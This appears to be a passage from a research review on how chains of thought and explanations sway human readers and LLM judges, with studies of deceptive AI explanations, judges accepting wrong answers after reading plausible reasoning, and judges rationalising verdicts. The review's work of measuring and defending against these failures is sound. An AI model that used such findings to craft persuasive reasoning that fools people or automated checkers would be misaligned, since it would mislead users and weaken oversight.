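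The effect of explanations may also depend on the subject. In a parallel experiment, 610 people judged trivia, and explanations for wrong verdicts had no statistically significant additional effect. However, at least one trivia item appears to have had the wrong answer key. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are bright orange.

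### Does bad logic put people off?

Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI's verdict is correct. This is the logicians' sense of "valid" from the first section, so a valid explanation can be false. The smooth train chain mistakes 95 minutes for 1 hour 45 minutes, but it is valid because its answer follows from that mistake. An argument that the train must arrive at 11:25 because it is painted blue would be invalid. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes the invalid explanations more simply as unrelated to the headline.

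When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, people rated the headline about 2.58 if the explanation was valid and 2.35 if it was invalid. With no explanation, the rating was 2.39, so an irrelevant argument seems to have added nothing. When the AI called a true headline false, validity made almost no difference (2.48 for valid explanations, 2.46 for invalid ones).

This is weak evidence that people notice bad logic. The experiment used only 28 headlines, so the result for false headlines probably depends on about seven valid and seven invalid explanations. The valid and invalid explanations may also have differed in other ways, since the researchers did not write both versions of the same explanation. The figures are also uncertain because the regression table lists all 11,780 ratings, although the text says the analysis includes only those with explanations.

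Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people logical reasoning. This could help readers spot irrelevant arguments, but not the error in the smooth train chain, which they can catch only if they know or check how many minutes are in an hour. In the experiment, people who scored higher on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations.

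### Ease of reading and the feeling of understanding

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily people take in information. In a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, people were more likely to judge statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the text color made them easy to read. In Oppenheimer's 2006 experiments, needlessly complicated words made readers think an author less intelligent. By analogy, a clearly written chain of thought might seem more accurate than a clumsy one with the same steps.

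The available studies of model reasoning don't directly test what makes wrong reasoning convincing. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, 100 people rated how understandable and predictable different kinds of reasoning were, but not whether they trusted the answers. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of interactive displays for reasoning traces, most participants linked trust to understanding, and one said that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result". Others became more doubtful when the reasoning showed repeated hesitation and self-checking. But participants judged nearly all the answers correctly with every display, so the study can't show whether wrong reasoning is more convincing when it is easier to read.

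Other results don't fit a simple link between ease of reading and trust. Participants in Palod and colleagues' exam-problem study found full traces less helpful than summaries but accepted slightly more answers with a trace. That difference is within sampling error, and traces are also longer. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in length or reading level, so ease of reading is unlikely to explain their different effects.

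Readers may also think they understand an argument better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil named a related effect the "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. People in their experiments rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, tried to write out how the devices worked, and then usually lowered their ratings. Danry and colleagues cite this work as evidence that superficial explanations make people overestimate their understanding, but the original experiments mainly tested people's confidence in what they already knew, not their response to someone else's explanation.

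Chains of thought may create a similar illusion. Someone who reads the smooth chain of thought about the train may feel that they understand the calculation until they have to convert 95 minutes themselves. Researchers could test this by asking readers to rate their understanding, reproduce a step without looking, and then rate their understanding again. None of the experiments in this section did this.

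Feeling knowledgeable, though, seems to give people little protection. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated themselves more expert in a subject were not clearly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers (discrimination of 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest). In Danry and colleagues' study, self-rated knowledge made almost no difference to whether people believed false headlines with deceptive explanations. The paper reports that people who felt more knowledgeable were more likely to believe them, but the coefficient it cites is again only part of the total, and adding the other terms gives a difference of about −0.05 points.

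## How does written reasoning sway an LLM judge?

People accept an answer more often when they read an argument for it, and many LLM judges do too. The main test of this on text is *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, April 2026), in which ten models judged answers with and without the reasoning behind them.

### Ten judges, with and without the chain

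Tu and colleagues drew 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (several facts combined), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH500 (competition mathematics). In the main experiment, the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote a chain of thought and an answer to each question. The judge replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was right and "uncertain" if not, without writing any reasoning of its own. "Uncertain" counts as a rejection here, though it may express only doubt.

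The paper's "overconfidence" figure is the share of all answers that were wrong and accepted. On Natural Questions, 76.8% of the answers were wrong, so an overconfidence of 38.2% means that the judge accepted 38.2 ÷ 76.8, or about 50%, of the wrong answers. The same conversion for six of the judges gives these rates, from which d′ (how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones) follows:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with chain | Right answers accepted: answer only | Right answers accepted: with chain | d′: answer only | d′: with chain |
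|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% | 1.02 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% | 1.35 | 0.89 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 75% | 85% | 1.54 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% | 1.73 | 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% | 1.88 | 1.59 |

All seven judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak accepted more wrong answers when they saw the chain of thought, while the three strong ones (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) accepted fewer. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use the reasoning as evidence. Claude's verdicts, for example, were correct for 84.0% of the answers with the chain and 75.8% without it.

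However, Claude also became much stricter. Its rejection of right answers rose from about 9% to 44%, which did little harm to its overall accuracy because only 23.2% of the answers were right. If half had been right and the rates had stayed the same, Claude would have been correct 81% of the time without the chain and 74% with it. All ten judges had a lower d′ with the chain. Most of these drops are individually within sampling error, and they aren't independent evidence because all the judges saw the same answers. Still, there is no sign that the chains made any judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

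On GSM8K, leniency raised accuracy because 94% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B's verdicts were correct 75.2% of the time without the chain of thought and 94.6% with it, even though it accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers with the chain and only 12 without it. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would think the chains had greatly improved this judge.

Tu and colleagues removed this distortion by using 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH500 problems. Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of the wrong answers without the chain and 59 with it. With the chain, Claude accepted 38 wrong answers instead of 49, but it also rejected 15 right answers instead of 2. GPT-4o was by far the best judge on this set, accepting one wrong answer without the chain and six with it.

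The chain's effect on the judge doesn't seem to depend on who wrote it. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them immediately after giving them, and 61.7% when it judged them as an outside reader with the chain.

### Coherent chains and stronger writers

Tu and colleagues suggest that a chain can mislead a weak judge by staying coherent after an early mistake. In their example, someone asks who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is. Qwen3-8B's chain first places the song on the wrong album, *American Idiot* instead of *21st Century Breakdown*. It then "recalls" that a fan called Amanda Kessel took part in the video and answers with her name. The reference answer is Lisa Stelly, but weak judges accepted Kessel after reading the chain.

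The example fits the explanation only loosely, because naming Kessel is a second error that doesn't follow from the wrong album. A judge that knows the band's albums could take the first mistake as a warning about the rest, but a judge that doesn't know them has nothing to check the story against. The smooth chain about the train is a clearer case of a coherent argument built on an early error.

Strong judges did much worse when a stronger model wrote the chains of thought. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 53.6% of the Natural Questions items wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 12% of these wrong answers without DeepSeek's reasoning and 63% with it. GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose from 17% to 87%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 18% to 94% when it judged its own answers. Claude's d′, a measure of how well it distinguished right answers from wrong ones, fell from 2.59 to 0.42, far more than chance could explain.

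These judges had doubted most of the wrong answers before they saw the chains, so the chains overcame correct doubts. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's chains are more plausible and better structured than Qwen's, but they didn't test which features made the difference. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because Claude's leniency varied oddly between sets of answers. Without chains, it accepted 91% of Qwen3-8B's right answers but only 29% of the larger Qwen3-32B's.

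### Adding irrelevant facts

To find out what judges respond to, Tu and colleagues interrupted the argument in Qwen3-8B's chains with true but irrelevant general knowledge, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In other versions, some or all of the inserted statements were false, such as the claim that the orbit takes 100 days. The table gives the share of all answers that each judge accepted. In this set, 44.8% of the answers were right.

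| What the judge saw | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.0% | 50.6% | 45.2% |
| Ordinary chain | 91.0% | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| True facts at the start | 61.0% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| True facts at the end | 86.0% | 39.2% | 1.8% |
| False facts at the start | 47.6% | 23.4% | 0.0% |
| False facts at the end | 76.2% | 36.2% | 10.0% |

Inserting irrelevant facts into the chain of thought made all three judges accept fewer answers, especially when the facts came first. Llama-3.1-8B hardly reacted, though, and still accepted more than 90%. Tu and colleagues describe the drop as an effect of fluency. But the inserted sentences are fluent, so the judges may have reacted to their irrelevance, or to the oddness of opening a chain about a pop song with the freezing point of water.

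Making the facts false had a smaller and less consistent effect. Qwen3-8B accepted fewer answers, but GPT-4o accepted slightly more when the false facts came at the start, and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted more when they came at the end. The "all false" version printed in the paper's appendix still includes the true statement that the Pacific is the largest ocean. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that interrupting a chain lowers acceptance, but weaker evidence that judges respond to the factual errors themselves.

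A lower acceptance rate doesn't mean better judgment. When true facts with no bearing on correctness came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of answers, so it must have rejected about 98% of the right ones.

### Are newer judges harder to sway?

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as judges in October, several of them newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions were about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 84 right answers and 96 wrong ones, along with the explanations for them. Each judge saw the image and the same answer with different explanations, or with none.

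| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: no explanation | Wrong answers accepted: with chain | Right answers accepted: no explanation | Right answers accepted: with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% | 87.5% | 79.3% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.4% | 69.8% | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 72.9% | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 65.6% | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5% | 36.5% | 90.5% | 86.9% |
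| Average of all 14 | 57.6% | 71.4% | 76.7% | 88.3% |

On average, chains of thought made the judges more lenient without clearly changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones (d′). The effect was largest in the eight open models, whose acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by about 20 percentage points. Four of the six proprietary models also accepted more wrong answers, by 4 to 13 points depending on the model and the kind of explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Luna's improvement didn't carry over to a second set of images, where explanations made it more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro's change of two points amounts to only two of the 96 wrong answers.

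Short post-hoc explanations and arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, each had nearly the same average effect as a chain of thought. Three models, two of which were also among the 14 judges, rated how rhetorical each technique sounded. These ratings were unrelated to how many wrong answers the judges accepted, so an argument can mislead a judge without being manipulative.

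The content of the explanation mattered. Empty text shaped like an explanation made judges very slightly stricter, and a chain taken from a different question made all 14 much stricter. This agrees with the effect of Tu and colleagues' irrelevant facts. Judges seem to become more lenient when they read reasons for the particular answer, even if the image contradicts those reasons. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted 36–39% when given a plausible explanation and 10% when given an empty one.

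On 70 easy questions, the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time themselves. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation, but 77% of those that came with a persuasive argument, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why judges accept wrong answers.

Tu and colleagues did not let their judges reason before giving a verdict, which might have made the judges easier to mislead. But when Cai and colleagues had judges reason first, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers. Of the prompts they tried, telling judges to decide conservatively worked best, increasing rejections of wrong answers by about a quarter on average. The effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B to a loss of 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B, so developers would have to test the prompt on the judge they use.

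In other tasks, models have erred both by accepting wrong work and by rejecting correct work. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model reviewed another's answer. In every pairing, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, endorsing a wrong answer was a more common mistake than objecting to a right one. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs that checked whether AI agents had completed their tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best, but every model's programs were worse at accepting valid solutions (21–70% accepted) than at rejecting invalid ones (79–96% rejected). This resembles Claude Sonnet 4.5's over-rejection, although writing a checking program differs from reading an argument.

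Asking several judges may help less than expected. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated checking, cites a finding that nine frontier judges provide only about two independent votes because they tend to make the same mistakes.

The best recent judges can resist an ordinary explanation that would mislead an older or smaller one, but being newer doesn't guarantee this. GPT-5.4 is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still became more lenient. The two studies also used different questions and different writers. Nobody has yet used the newest models as judges to repeat the test in which DeepSeek's chains misled Claude.

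### Checking one step at a time

A judge can also check a chain step by step instead of giving one verdict on the whole, but an early error can still affect how it judges later steps. In the smooth train chain, "the train arrives at 11:25" follows from the false conversion, "the journey takes 1 hour 45 minutes", so a judge that sees the conversion may mark the arrival time as sound.

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, deal with this by judging each step only from claims that have already passed. They call the method Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability. It starts from the facts in the question, which it takes as given. A language model then estimates the probability that these facts support the first step. The method keeps the step as a premise with that probability, moves on to the next step, and repeats the whole process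 many times. The score of a step is its average over N runs:

score of step k = (1 ÷ N) × sum over runs of P(step k follows from the claims kept in that run)

Suppose the model gives the false conversion a probability of 0.2, so the conversion is kept as a premise in about a fifth of the runs. If the arrival time of 11:25 gets 0.9 when the conversion is among the premises and 0 when it isn't, the arrival time's score is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. A judge that took every earlier step as a premise would give the arrival time 0.9.

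One of the paper's tests uses invented rules such as "from SG, derive C6". In a sample chain, the seventh claim derives SG from a rule that doesn't exist, and the eighth correctly applies a real rule to SG. A judge that read the whole chain caught the error in the seventh claim but gave the eighth a perfect score. The paper's method gave both claims 0.

The study compared three ways of checking reasoning steps on four datasets, all using GPT-4o mini. The scores are macro-F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms and gives sound and unsound steps equal weight (1 is perfect).

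| Dataset | Whole chain at once | Each step from all earlier claims | Each step from accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (includes mathematics) | 0.643 | 0.596 | 0.640 |
| DeltaBench (long chains) | 0.381 | 0.699 | 0.708 |
| ClaimTrees (invented rules) | 0.628 | 0.491 | 0.903 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 0.530 | 0.428 | 0.633 |

On DeltaBench, almost all the improvement came from judging the steps separately, since discarding doubtful premises added only 0.009. Discarding them made a large difference on ClaimTrees and the recipes, but You and colleagues built those datasets to contain errors that spread. They note that natural chains contain fewer such errors and that annotators don't always mark them. On PRMBench, reading the whole chain worked just as well, and it worked better with the smaller Qwen3-4B (0.675 against 0.636).

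The "guarantees" in the paper's title cover only how many runs are needed to estimate a score accurately. For a ten-step chain, 265 runs bring every score within 0.1 of its true average with 90% confidence. That average still depends on the model's own judgments. If the model confidently accepts that 95 minutes is 1 hour 45, more runs will only repeat the mistake. You and colleagues acknowledge that their method can improve only on a model that already judges single steps well.

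Step-by-step checking also focuses on what the chain contains. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges passed 78–99% of solutions with a required step deleted (see the section on missed errors). The study's largest judge also missed most errors that were present in the text. It flagged 29.3% of solutions containing an invented supporting fact and 2.0% of intact ones.

### Comparing several chains

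Another approach is to have the model answer the same question several times and look for contradictions. Xu, Diao and colleagues (2024) built the R2PE benchmark for this purpose in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*. It contains about 38,300 cases from eight datasets and six models, all now old. Each case has five chains of thought, and the most common answer counts as the model's final answer.

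The simplest warning sign is disagreement among the five answers, but most of the answers can agree and still be wrong. In one case, four of the five chains ended with the wrong answer that an actor in the film *Hostage for a Day* was American. Their reasoning still conflicted, because different chains had different actors in the same role.

Xu and colleagues' score averages agreement among the answers and consistency among the chains. A small language model measures consistency by comparing the chains in pairs. For each sentence in one chain, it finds the sentence in the other that best supports it, counting contradiction against support. The least supported sentence sets the score for the pair, so one serious conflict is enough to lower it.

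This score predicted wrong answers better than agreement among the answers alone, raising F1 by an average of 5.1 points. Part of that gain came from flagging more answers as wrong. Among GPT-4's answers to HotpotQA questions, the new score caught 68 wrong answers that agreement had missed, but it also flagged 53 right answers that agreement had passed. A measure that doesn't depend on the flagging threshold also rose by about 3 points, so the chains do seem to contain some extra information.

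Xu and colleagues read the 53 false alarms. In 14, the chains did conflict even though the answer was right, as in the lucky train chain. In another 14, some chains included correct information that the others lacked, and in 7 the chains solved the problem in different ways. The remaining 18 were mistakes by the small model that compared the sentences. Consistency checks can also miss errors, since five chains that all wrongly convert 95 minutes to 1 hour 45 minutes would agree perfectly.

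### When judges rationalise their verdicts

Many judges also write reasons for their verdicts, and these can be as unreliable as the reasoning being judged. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* sorted such reasons into four types, including shortcuts, where the judge repeats a claim from the debate as though it had verified it, and rationalisations, where it constructs a plausible argument for the wrong verdict. The paper links these failures to how easily the judge can check a claim. A judge can test an invented rule for a visual puzzle against several worked examples, but an invented account of what a program does looks plausible to a judge that doesn't run the code.

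*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) looked for rationalisation by changing the source labels on summaries while keeping the texts the same. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries and explained their choices. In most experiments, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries, but the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older summarising program. Changing the labels should not affect a judge that assesses only the texts.

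Labels naming each summary's source strongly affected Gemma-2-9B's choices. Without labels, it chose the first summary in 540 of 1,000 comparisons. When a label credited that summary to a language model, Gemma chose it all 1,000 times. But with the labels swapped, Gemma still chose the first summary 800 times, which is hard to explain if it was simply following the label.

Evidence on how swapped labels affect the written explanations is mixed. The explanations changed substantially even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance of about 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, a distance that large would make the two explanations nearly opposite in meaning. That is implausible for two defences of the same choice, so the figure may measure something else. A more direct measure is how often the explanation's wording matched the label, which was about 43% for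 Mistral-7B and 25–35% for Llama-3.1-8B, but at most about 10% for the other three models.

Tapwal and colleagues then gave judges summaries with swapped labels, recorded their verdicts and revealed the true labels. Judges changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time, although the summaries were the same. Having them consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made almost no difference (76–82%).

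A stricter procedure, which the paper calls Proof-Before-Preference, worked much better. The judge first wrote notes on each summary, with quotations, and then had to base its scores and verdict on those notes alone, without editing them. Judges using this method changed their verdicts only 5–22% of the time.

Much of this stability came from judges calling the comparison a tie. Without labels, judges using the stricter procedure called a tie in 82–94% of cases, while judges giving a direct verdict never did. Two human annotators called 94 and 92 of 100 sampled pairs ties, so a tie was usually the right verdict. But pairs this similar can't show whether the procedure also helps a judge recognise when one summary is worse.

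## How closely do LLM judges' ratings match people's?

LLM judges match people closely on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a model tried to solve a problem, but poorly on how trustworthy a text seems. Researchers usually test a judge by having people label a sample of the same items. The last column of the table below shows how well the people agreed with each other, which is a fair target for the judge.

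| Question | Text | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model try to solve the problem or call it unsolvable? | Chains of thought | κ = 0.94 | κ = 0.96 |
| Which answer does this passage support? | Parts of a reasoning model's output | κ = 0.92 | κ = 0.92 |
| Does this passage point out a planted flaw? | Parts of a reasoning model's output | κ = 0.70 | κ = 0.70 |
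| How good is the reasoning (1–5)? | Chains of thought | ρ = 0.73 | Not measured |
| How good is the reasoning (1–5)? | Explanations of forecasts | Average gap of 0.42 points | Not reported |
| How good is the answer (0–100)? | Short answers | r = 0.28 and 0.34 (two judges) | r = 0.97 |
| How trustworthy would this feel? | News-style passages | ρ = 0.22 | ρ = 0.44 |

Kappas (κ) and correlations (ρ and r) measure different things, so a kappa of 0.70 and a ρ of 0.73 are not equivalent. The judges and the raters also differ from row to row.

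### Labels with a definite answer

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, which studied how models respond to mathematics problems that have no solution, reports the highest agreement. Llama-3.3-70B labelled each chain of thought according to whether the model tried to solve the problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. Two of the authors labelled 100 of the same chains. If the two labels were about equally common, the kappas mean that the judge's labels differed from each author's on three chains, and the two authors' labels differed from each other on two.

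One problem in the study was to count the license plates that can be made with two different letters that must also be the same. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the contradiction and calculated an answer, so the judge labelled the problem "solved". The judge had been instructed to ignore whether the reasoning was correct and whether the problem could be solved. The kappa of 0.94 therefore shows that the judge could identify what a model had done, but doesn't show that it could assess whether the model was right to do it. Several of the study's prompts also required models to write their verdict in a box at the end, which makes the label easy to identify.

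In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) used labels that require closer reading. They put flawed reasoning at the start of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. OpenAI's o3 then labelled which answer each part of the output supported and whether the model had explicitly pointed out the flaw. Eight graduate students checked 1,035 of these decisions. On both questions, o3 agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other.

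The students had the correct answer and the flawed passage in front of them and only had to say whether the model's later text mentioned the flaw, so this result doesn't mean that o3 was as good as they were at finding flaws. For example, if the planted passage turns 95 minutes into 1 hour 45 minutes, a model that continues "wait, 95 minutes is 1 hour 35" has pointed out the flaw, but one that ends at 11:15 without mentioning it has not.

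The drop in kappa from 0.92 to 0.70 also overstates how much harder the flaw question was. The judge's labels matched the students' about 95% of the time for the supported answer and 94% for the flaw. Agreement of 94% and a kappa of 0.70 imply a chance agreement of about 79%, as expected if only about one passage in eight pointed out the flaw. When a label is that rare, a few disagreements lower kappa a lot.

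Graduate students also reviewed 70 of the planted passages to check that each was coherent, believable to a non-expert and likely to lead a reader to one particular wrong answer. Pairs of students agreed on 85.5% of these decisions, a lower rate than for the other labels. Lower agreement is to be expected when people have to predict what will mislead someone else, but 70 passages is a small sample.

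### Scores for the quality of reasoning

In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score chains of thought from nine open models on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. By "faithfulness" they mean that a chain is consistent with itself, not that it reports what led the model to its answer. Ten people each scored 50 different chains, giving 2,000 pairs of human and judge scores. The rank correlation was 0.73, and the two scores were within one point in 78% of the pairs.

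The 78% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Two raters choosing at random from 1 to 5 would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, or 78% of the time if they chose only from 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is better evidence, because random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

Some of that correlation probably comes from easy contrasts between weak and strong models, though. When the judge scored randomly chosen chains from each model, Gemma-7B averaged 42 out of 100 and the two best models averaged 77. The judge and the people also saw the correct answer, so they could mark down a chain with a wrong answer without finding the mistake in it. Only one person scored each chain, so the study can't show whether the correlation between two people's scores would have been higher than 0.73.

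People can also reasonably disagree about what counts as good reasoning. In one chain, a small DeepSeek model is asked to find the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132 and add 11. It first gets 4 for the factor, then 12, writes that it is confused, and repeats the calculation several times before reaching the right total of 23. The chain scored 2 out of 5 on all four qualities, in line with the instructions to penalise contradictions and repetition, but a reader who values self-checking might score it higher.

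In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) had models forecast real events, such as who would win a basketball championship, and explain their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including how well they weighed evidence and recognised uncertainty. Human raters scored 170 of the explanations without seeing Claude's scores. Their scores differed from Claude's by 0.42 points on average, and more than 94% were within one point. Yang and colleagues call the gaps "strikingly low".

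A small average gap between a judge's ratings and people's proves little when most scores are similar. Suppose people rate 100 explanations and give seventy 4s, twenty 3s and ten 5s. A judge that gave every explanation a 4 without reading it would be off by only 0.30 points on average and never by more than one, but its scores wouldn't show which explanations were better.

Claude's average scores for eight of the eleven models were between 3.4 and 3.9. Scores for individual explanations vary more than these averages, so Claude's scores were probably more informative than those of the judge in the example. A correlation would show whether Claude and the human raters preferred the same explanations, but Yang and colleagues report only the gaps.

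Disagreement also has causes other than vague questions. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The answers came from GPT-2, a tiny and very old model, and were not chains of thought. The people's scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average, but the two models' scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34.

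People's ratings correlated at 0.97 with each other, so they evidently found the question clear enough, and the judges' low correlations with people point to weak judges. However, 0.97 is surprisingly high for people working independently on a 100-point scale, and the ratings would be worth repeating. LLaMA scored the answers 23 points too high on average, and Qwen almost 10 points too high. Yet both judges were very consistent when they scored each answer three times. LLaMA gave the same score every time for 97% of the answers, and Qwen for 92%. Repeating a judge's ratings therefore can't replace comparing them with people's.

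### Ratings of trust

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge's ratings of AI-written passages with people's. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated how believable each passage would feel to an average reader, from 0 to 1. Two people rated 180 of the passages for trustworthiness, from 1 to 5. The passages were news-style accounts of subjects such as elections, health and finance. They didn't work through a problem to an answer, so the results may not apply to chains of thought.

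The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the average of the two people's ratings, and the two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with each other. Noise in the human ratings explains only a little of the judge's low figure. A standard formula estimates how reliable the average of two raters is, and dividing by the square root of the result removes the effect of their noise:

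reliability of the average = 2 × 0.438 ÷ (1 + 0.438) = 0.61

corrected correlation = 0.222 ÷ √0.61 = 0.28

Even with ratings averaged over a large crowd of similar people, the judge's correlation would therefore be only about 0.28.

Comparing 0.22 with 0.44 understates the gap between the judge and a person, because the judge's ratings were compared with the average of two people's ratings, which is less noisy than one person's. A third person similar to the first two would be expected to have a correlation of about 0.52 with that average (0.438 ÷ √0.719, where 0.719 is half of 1 + 0.438). This estimate is approximate because the formulas are meant for ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations.

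However, the way Kanaan and colleagues chose the passages may have lowered the judge's correlation. Two thirds of them had passed a filter requiring a judge rating of at least 0.60. Most rejected passages failed because GPT-4o-mini gave them low ratings for how likely people were to share them, not for believability. The judge's ratings may therefore have covered a narrow range, which tends to lower a correlation.

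People also agreed more often about trustworthiness when they compared passages than when they rated them on a scale. The two people gave the same rating to only 46% of the passages, partly because one gave higher ratings (an average of 3.53, against 2.75). When two people instead chose the more trustworthy of two passages, they agreed on 87% of 200 pairs (κ = 0.79).

The judge still didn't match people well on these pairs. In 46 of them, the judge accepted one passage and rejected the other, and both people picked the same winner. That winner was the accepted passage in 29 of the 46 pairs (63%), which could be chance (p = 0.10).

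Both this study and that of Pathak and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so a difference between models doesn't explain the gap between 0.22 and 0.73. The gap fits the idea that agreement falls as the question becomes less definite. But in Pathak and colleagues' study, the judge also had the correct answers, and the texts varied more in quality.

As with people, a model's self-reported trust also does not always predict what it will do. In another experiment, Kanaan and colleagues had five models rate the credibility of false notices, such as payment demands. A user then asked the model to do what the notice said, using simulated tools. Depending on the model, it complied with 27–99% of the notices it had rated 3 or lower out of 7. When the user merely forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, the overall compliance rate for these low-rated notices fell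 from 67% to 27%.

### Why agreement with people is not accuracy

Agreement with people shows that a judge is accurate only if the people are accurate. For yes/no decisions, this relationship is exact. When a judge and a person agree, they are either both right or both wrong. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The judge's accuracy can therefore differ from the person's by no more than the share of items on which they disagree:

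|judge's accuracy − person's accuracy| ≤ 1 − agreement

In Palod and colleagues' exam-problem experiment, people who saw full reasoning traces made the correct decision 60.5% of the time. A judge that agreed with them on 90% of the answers would be right between 50.5% and 70.5% of the time, so close agreement would prevent it from being highly accurate.

A perfect judge would agree with the same people on only 60.5% of the answers, with a kappa of about 0.21, while a judge that copied all their decisions, mistakes included, would have a kappa of 1. Anyone who chose between the two by their agreement with people would therefore pick the less accurate judge.

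People and judges can also agree because they miss the same errors. In Park and colleagues' moral-reasoning experiment, people reported an error in 39.4% of the chains with a missing step, and a judge given the same question reported one in 31%. If people had flagged every chain that the judge flagged, the two would agree on about 92% of these chains, even though both would have missed the error in about 61% of them.

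Mistakes that an LLM judge shares with people are harmless if the judge stands in for human raters, but not if it picks answers (see the first section). An agreement figure doesn't show how often both were wrong, so a comparison also needs the correct verdict for each item. Researchers can then measure agreement separately for the items people got right and those they got wrong.

### What changes when the truth is known

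Kanaan and colleagues have all three kinds of information, but not for the same texts. They checked 150 of the passages that GPT-4o-mini had accepted and found none that were verifiably false. The comparison with human ratings therefore provides little evidence about whether the judge or the people were better at spotting falsehoods.

In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini's ratings averaged 5.20 out of 7 for real news items and 2.77 for claims that fact-checkers had found false. So a judge whose ratings barely match people's may still separate true claims from false ones. Kanaan and colleagues caution that models may have recognised some of the false claims from their training, and no people rated these items for comparison.

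Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had both the highest-rated explanations (3.88 out of 5) and the best Brier score (0.184). Llama 4 Scout had the lowest-rated explanations (2.68) and the worst Brier score (0.219) among the eleven models whose explanations Claude scored.

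Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between the judge's ratings of explanation quality and forecast accuracy is about 0.89. This is better evidence for the judge than its average gap of 0.42 points from the human raters. But it only shows that the judge could rank models. A single model's forecasts may be no more accurate when their explanations are rated higher.

Researchers also know the truth when they plant an impossible claim. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) cites earlier studies in which meaningless equations made research seem better to non-experts and irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more convincing. It tested whether the appearance of rigour also sways language models.

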